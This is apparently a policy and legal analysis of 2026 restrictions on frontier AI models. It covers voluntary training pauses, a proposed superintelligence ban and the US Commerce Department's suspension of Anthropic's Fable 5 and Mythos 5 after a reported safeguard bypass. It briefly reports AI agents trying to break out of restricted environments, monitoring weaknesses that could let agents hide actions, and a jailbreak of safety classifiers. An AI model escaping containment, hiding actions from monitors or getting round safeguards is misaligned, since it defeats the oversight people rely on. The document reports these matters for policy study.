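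The pause also produced evidence of previously unknown flaws in the restricted environments. Teams of AI agents found them by trying to break out, and OpenAI repaired them before it resumed training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI planned a new run instead of resuming the affected one. But the company had both set the condition for resuming training and decided whether it had met it. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

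An earlier pause had a less definite end. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company's largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller experiments established "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much evidence would be enough. A company can tolerate that vagueness when it restricts only itself, but if an authority imposed such a condition, the developer would not know what it had to prove.

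Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected security specialists, in a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Google wanted to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before a wider release. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that ordinary subscribers got the model about two weeks later. The head start is useful only if defenders can fix the flaws they find in that time. Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, but Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

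Anthropic's delay also covers use inside the company. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic limited its employees' access because the model, without better safeguards, was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The company found that its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. The delay is due to end on 11 January 2027, six weeks after the announcement. Anthropic allowed itself to extend that date, but outsiders can at least see whether it does.

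These examples show that large developers can bear pauses of between eleven days and six weeks. They show less about the burden of a state order, since each company chose when to pause and could resume whenever it liked. Voluntary pauses are also a poor substitute for regulation. Stelling and colleagues found that company safety frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to competitors' models, so if every company lowers its standards a little, each can still claim to be no worse than the rest.

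Companies may also face legal trouble for slowing down together. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development. A public rule that applies to every developer would avoid much of this problem. Amodei prefers mandatory training pauses to limits on computing power, because a developer can end a pause sooner by building better safeguards. He has suggested new legislation that would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

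### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal considered here is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and which has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

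Nobody can yet test such a system, so in police law terms the permanent ban is a precaution against a risk. Congress can decide to take precautions, but part of the definition is vague and does not mention harm. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Current models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and hacking, and it is unclear how many more fields would make the range "broad" enough to expose a developer to prison.

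The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity. This ability is much closer to the feared harm, but there is no agreed test for it.

The pause is harder to justify than the ban because it also stops systems that fall short of superintelligence. Supporters can answer that nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a system people can't control, so a later order to stop might come too late. They would still need evidence about how likely such a system is.

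The pause is also unusual in that it would end only once the government had set up an agency and written rules. A developer could not end it by proving that its model was safe. If Congress delayed the agency's budget, the pause would continue even if new research had removed the reason for it. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill, sets a similar condition by stopping data centre construction until legislation safeguards the public from AI. A deadline for the agency, or a right to apply for individual permission in the meantime, would make the pause easier to defend.

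### When an order must end

In May 2011, during a deadly outbreak of a gut bacterium, Hamburg's health authority named Spanish cucumbers as a source. It had found dangerous bacteria on them, but further tests showed that these were not the outbreak strain, and investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts. Vegetable sales had meanwhile collapsed across Europe, and the EU set aside €210 million for the growers. Under the German rule on apparent danger, such a warning is not unlawful merely because it later proves wrong.

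The rule protects the original decision but not necessarily its continuation. German courts normally judge an order with continuing effect by the facts at the time of their own ruling. A suspension that was lawful in June can therefore be unlawful in August if evaluators cleared the model in July. Bavaria's police act also allows a measure only until it has achieved its purpose or it becomes clear that it cannot. A suspension meant to keep an ability away from criminals therefore loses its basis once they can download an equally capable model, even though the suspended model is as dangerous as before.

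Developers should not have to sue to make an authority notice such changes. A sunset date ends the order automatically unless the authority renews it. The authority should set the date according to how long the tests take, and pause the countdown if the developer withholds information. Otherwise the developer could escape the order by stalling. Sunset dates work only if renewal requires new reasons. After the attacks of September 2001, the German parliament gave the intelligence services new powers for five years. It extended them several times and made them permanent in 2020.

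The burden of proof can change over the life of a restriction. In a free country the authority should justify the initial order and each renewal. But the developer holds most of the evidence, so it should have to hand over test results and logs, and the authority may draw unfavourable conclusions if it refuses. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI goes further for training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A legislature that makes developers prove safety must therefore specify what proof is good enough, because otherwise the requirement becomes a ban that no developer can end.

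German law decides who bears the loss from a false alarm separately from whether the order was lawful. A person who looked responsible for a danger that never existed can claim compensation as an uninvolved person could, unless he is to blame for the false appearance. Similarly, the Federal Soil Protection Act requires the authority to reimburse a landowner for tests that find no contamination, if he was not to blame for the suspicion. Police statutes generally exclude compensation for extraordinary lost profits, except in cases of hardship.

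American law is less generous. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. Courts had to weigh the circumstances of each case, and the majority thought halts of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

Full compensation for an AI restriction could run to billions of dollars and deter officials from imposing one. Without compensation, the developer alone pays for a precaution that protects everyone, which gives it a reason to hide early signs of trouble. When a suspicion proves unfounded, a legislature could reimburse the developer for tests and direct losses but not for lost profits, and pay nothing if the developer concealed evidence. This would also make a short delay easier to accept.

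### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already halted gain-of-function research for fear of a catastrophe that had not happened. These experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made bird flu pass between ferrets through the air. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

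On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The government didn't need to find that the work was dangerous, because it was restricting only its own spending. Privately funded laboratories could therefore continue. The halt affected 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let ten of them continue as exceptions. Several of these concerned MERS, which was then killing people, so a complete halt would also have harmed public health.

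The government set no end date, but it tied the pause to a review. A consulting firm compared the risks and benefits in a report of more than 1,000 pages, which an advisory board used to recommend a new policy. The firm mostly estimated how much riskier one experiment was than another, because the absolute probability of a laboratory-made pandemic was too uncertain. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department introduced a procedure for reviewing proposals one by one. Officials had decided that individual review could replace a general halt, although nobody had shown that the research was safe.

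The scope of the restriction remained in dispute. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that it funded through an American organisation. After Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, scientists and politicians argued for years over whether that decision was right. The 2017 procedure applied to work that officials "reasonably anticipated" would produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for not explaining what that phrase required. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

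## The 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, step by step

The gain-of-function pause covered only federal funding, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted a private company's product. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department ordered it to keep both models from every foreign national, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Officials acted after learning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and did not point to any harm the models had already done.

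### From the executive order to the shutdown

Officials had worried about Anthropic's models since April, when the company warned that hackers could misuse Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

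The framework therefore did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

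Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way round these safeguards. According to unnamed sources in Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it and stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models concerned him, including those from other companies.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes unnamed people who gave two differing accounts of Friday 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

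The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

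Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and let its foreign employees use the model again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the president had disclaimed any system of approval four weeks earlier.

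### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the partial easing, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne. OpenAI judged that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

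A company may hold back its own product without any finding of danger, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if companies did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). Companies cannot freely refuse a request backed by that warning.

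The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August, but it was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

The secrecy weakens the framework even if its contents are sensible. Officials may have good reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it. But if the threshold is secret too, a developer may not know when it applies, and a court cannot easily check whether officials treat companies alike. *Five questions the US government should answer*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that any trigger, whether published or classified, should only select models for closer assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*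 (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government's public case came mostly from David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so the administration "reluctantly" imposed the control. Unnamed senior officials also called the control a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). CyberScoop reported the administration's reasoning that if American researchers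 could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

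Anthropic's account of 30 June says that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws, and that the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and reports that all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from China did not deny China the ability to do this task.

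The company that made this comparison wanted its product back, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

Even if Anthropic's results are correct, they show only that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless. The technique might also have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It says the technique got some of these requests past the classifiers but did not give access to the model's dangerous abilities. The best test of this claim would be to try the technique on attacks that Mythos 5 can carry out and weaker models cannot. Neither side has published such a test.

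Kessler told the House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's office for testing AI models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the department acted against its own testers' view, or they formed that view after 12 June. The date and content of CAISI's first assessment would show which happened.

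The order may have had a second reason. Semafor reported that officials were concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a further, single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it. Concern about links to China would at least explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards gives little reason to restrict a model that only selected partners can use.

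### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American agencies have no general power to avert danger, so Lutnick needed authority from a statute. He used export controls, sending an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

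Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.

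The first ground allows the bureau to act by letter, but it covers only a limited set of countries, while Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. The second ground has no such limit, but *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from four House members of both parties, asks whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the Act as requiring. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that letters of this kind did not need one.

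It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

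Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

The department's best argument is based on how the regulations define technology. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the definition covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that such items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer itself may be controlled technology. If the safeguards cannot reliably stop such answers, the department can argue that it has to block access altogether. A second argument is that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

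These arguments could justify controls on certain answers, or on accounts that seem to be copying the model. They are less convincing for Lutnick's order, which restricted the models as a whole without specifying any dangerous kind of answer. The Harvard Law Review essay also compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a machine runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine version as an export.

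Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought a blanket ban would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, so the legal dispute depends on the facts about the bypass. The law applies most clearly to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model weights. But barring them could have excluded some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

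On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington, DC. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. The department lifted the controls a week later. No ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and a judge might now consider the case moot. Whether access to a hosted model is an export therefore remains open.

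### A suspicion or a danger?

The order applied to two specific models, so German police law would require a concrete danger. A single reported bypass normally supports only a suspicion of danger, unless the model is known to be capable of severe attacks and the bypass method is simple, reliable and public.

There is a serious case that this was a danger. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, which Amazon and another researcher both claimed to have bypassed within days of the launch, according to CyberScoop. Hostile intelligence services have the skill and the motive to do the same. Anthropic had also acknowledged that somebody would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

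Some of the harm would also be irreversible. Anthropic can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot take back attack code or a copy that a rival has trained on the model's answers. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of product they exist for. Hoefer argues that if a government waits for proof that a model gives adversaries something new, it may act too late to matter.

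The case for calling the danger a suspicion is that nobody has publicly shown that the bypass unlocks the model's dangerous abilities. Everyone agrees that the model is capable and that somebody got past a safeguard, but those two facts don't support a forecast of harm without evidence that the technique enables severe attacks. Anthropic's remark about a future universal bypass describes a latent danger, because harm becomes probable only once somebody finds one. That remark and Jassy's reported concerns apply equally to other companies' models.

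The severity of a possible attack does not fill this gap, although it affects how long a halt is reasonable. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a public model with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability would cause $67.9 billion a year in expected damage, which comes to about $3.3 billion over 18 days. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the bypass gave the public this ability, the suspension prevented about $330 million of expected damage, or $33 million if the chance was 1 per cent. The estimate depends on illustrative inputs, and nobody has published what the suspension cost.

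If other models already offer everything the bypass unlocked, the suspension prevented almost nothing, however severe the attacks might be. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks what a model adds to the tools adversaries already have. Under a capability-based approach, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models are available elsewhere. In police law, the capability-based approach is easier to defend as precaution, and precaution requires a decision by the legislature. An order against one company should at least be able to reduce the harm it is meant to prevent.

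On the public evidence, officials had only a suspicion of danger. That justified immediate tests and, if a statute had allowed it, a short halt while they ran. But officials may have known more on 12 June. If they did, lifting the controls later would not make the order unlawful under the German rule on apparent danger. Four missing facts would help decide between these two readings.

| Missing fact | Suspicion, if | Danger, if |
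|---|---|---|
| Effect of the technique on attacks that only Mythos 5 can carry out | It fails | It succeeds repeatedly |
| Who could use it | Specialists, after much effort | Anyone, because it is simple and already circulating |
| Government tests before 12 June | There were none, or the safeguards held | The safeguards failed on serious attacks |
| Access to Mythos 5 by groups linked to China | Only the single-source report exists | Account records confirm it |

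The first three rows concern Fable 5. The last row could support a separate order about Mythos 5, even if the bypass was as trivial as Anthropic says. The four House members asked Lutnick for several of these facts, including the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other public models had the same ability.

### Whether a milder measure would have worked

An order must be no harsher than necessary, so what happened before the letter arrived matters. If, as Sacks says, Amodei knew the details and refused to repair the flaw, the government had already tried a milder measure and failed. If Anthropic had 90 minutes and no information about the threat, it had no real chance to propose a milder measure. A written record of what officials told the company would show which account is correct.

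Milder measures were available in principle. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The department could have asked Anthropic to send all computer security requests to the weaker model until the tests were complete. Programmers would have complained, but people who used Fable 5 for translation or medical research could have kept it. Anthropic eventually did something similar by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. That classifier may not have been ready on 12 June, but a cruder block could probably have come sooner.

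Nationality was also a poor way to decide who should lose access. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using the bypass but shut out a Canadian hospital. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, which officials could have learned with a phone call, so the order shut out everyone, including the American security teams that used Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. The easing of 26 June was better designed because it restored the more powerful model first to vetted organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

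Other models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on the market, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on them. This unequal treatment raised suspicions of retaliation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts how Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that breaking with Anthropic had been right, while Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

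Kahn also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. That description may explain why officials were alarmed, but it is not evidence of whether a particular bypass works.

### How the order ended

The order had no end date, and Lutnick described how to apply for a licence but not what test Anthropic had to pass to get one. The length of the suspension is easier to defend than the procedure. Eighteen days is well within the range of the pauses that AI companies later imposed on themselves, and less than half the 45 days that the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. But the bill would also require the department to disclose its evidence and to hold a hearing if Anthropic asked for one.

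Private negotiation replaced those steps. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's list of commitments includes earlier government access to new models, a large amount of computing power for government tests and advance copies of its reports on misuse. The company describes these partly as a continuation of existing work. They may all be useful, but several have little to do with repairing one bypass. When officials don't state what would end an order, they can ask for concessions they could not have demanded directly.

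No court reviewed the order while it was in force. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from most ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The Pentagon dispute gives some idea of how judges might treat thin evidence. Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She struck down the supply-chain designation on 27 August and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

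That ruling does not settle the question. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit has allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The dispute also concerns what the government buys, so it is an imperfect guide to whether the government may restrict what a company offers the public.

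### Should the government be able to block a release?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the president now controls releases in secret and without a clear statute authorizing him to do so. It argues that he could, in theory, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The think tank calls the result "de facto licensing" that starkly contradicts the disclaimer in the June order. The legal contradiction is less clear, because the disclaimer limits only the section on frontier models and the order leaves the department's other powers intact.

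The libertarian Cato Institute distrusts regulation much more. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) opposes an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He still thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because a formal agency would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. After the suspension, he writes, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He wants Congress to set clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional veto.

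Anthropic also defends such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. On the day of the shutdown, the company repeated that it wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. But Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

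A statute would have to define how serious a bypass must be before officials may act. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can currently build a model impossible to misuse, so a rule against any bypass could rule out useful frontier models. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it.

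The scale requires much of what was missing in June, but its first criterion compares a bypass with the tools already available, including other AI models. As those models improve, the same bypass will receive a lower score, even if hospitals and power companies are no better protected. Congress could avoid this by also requiring officials to assess how much damage the unlocked ability could do.
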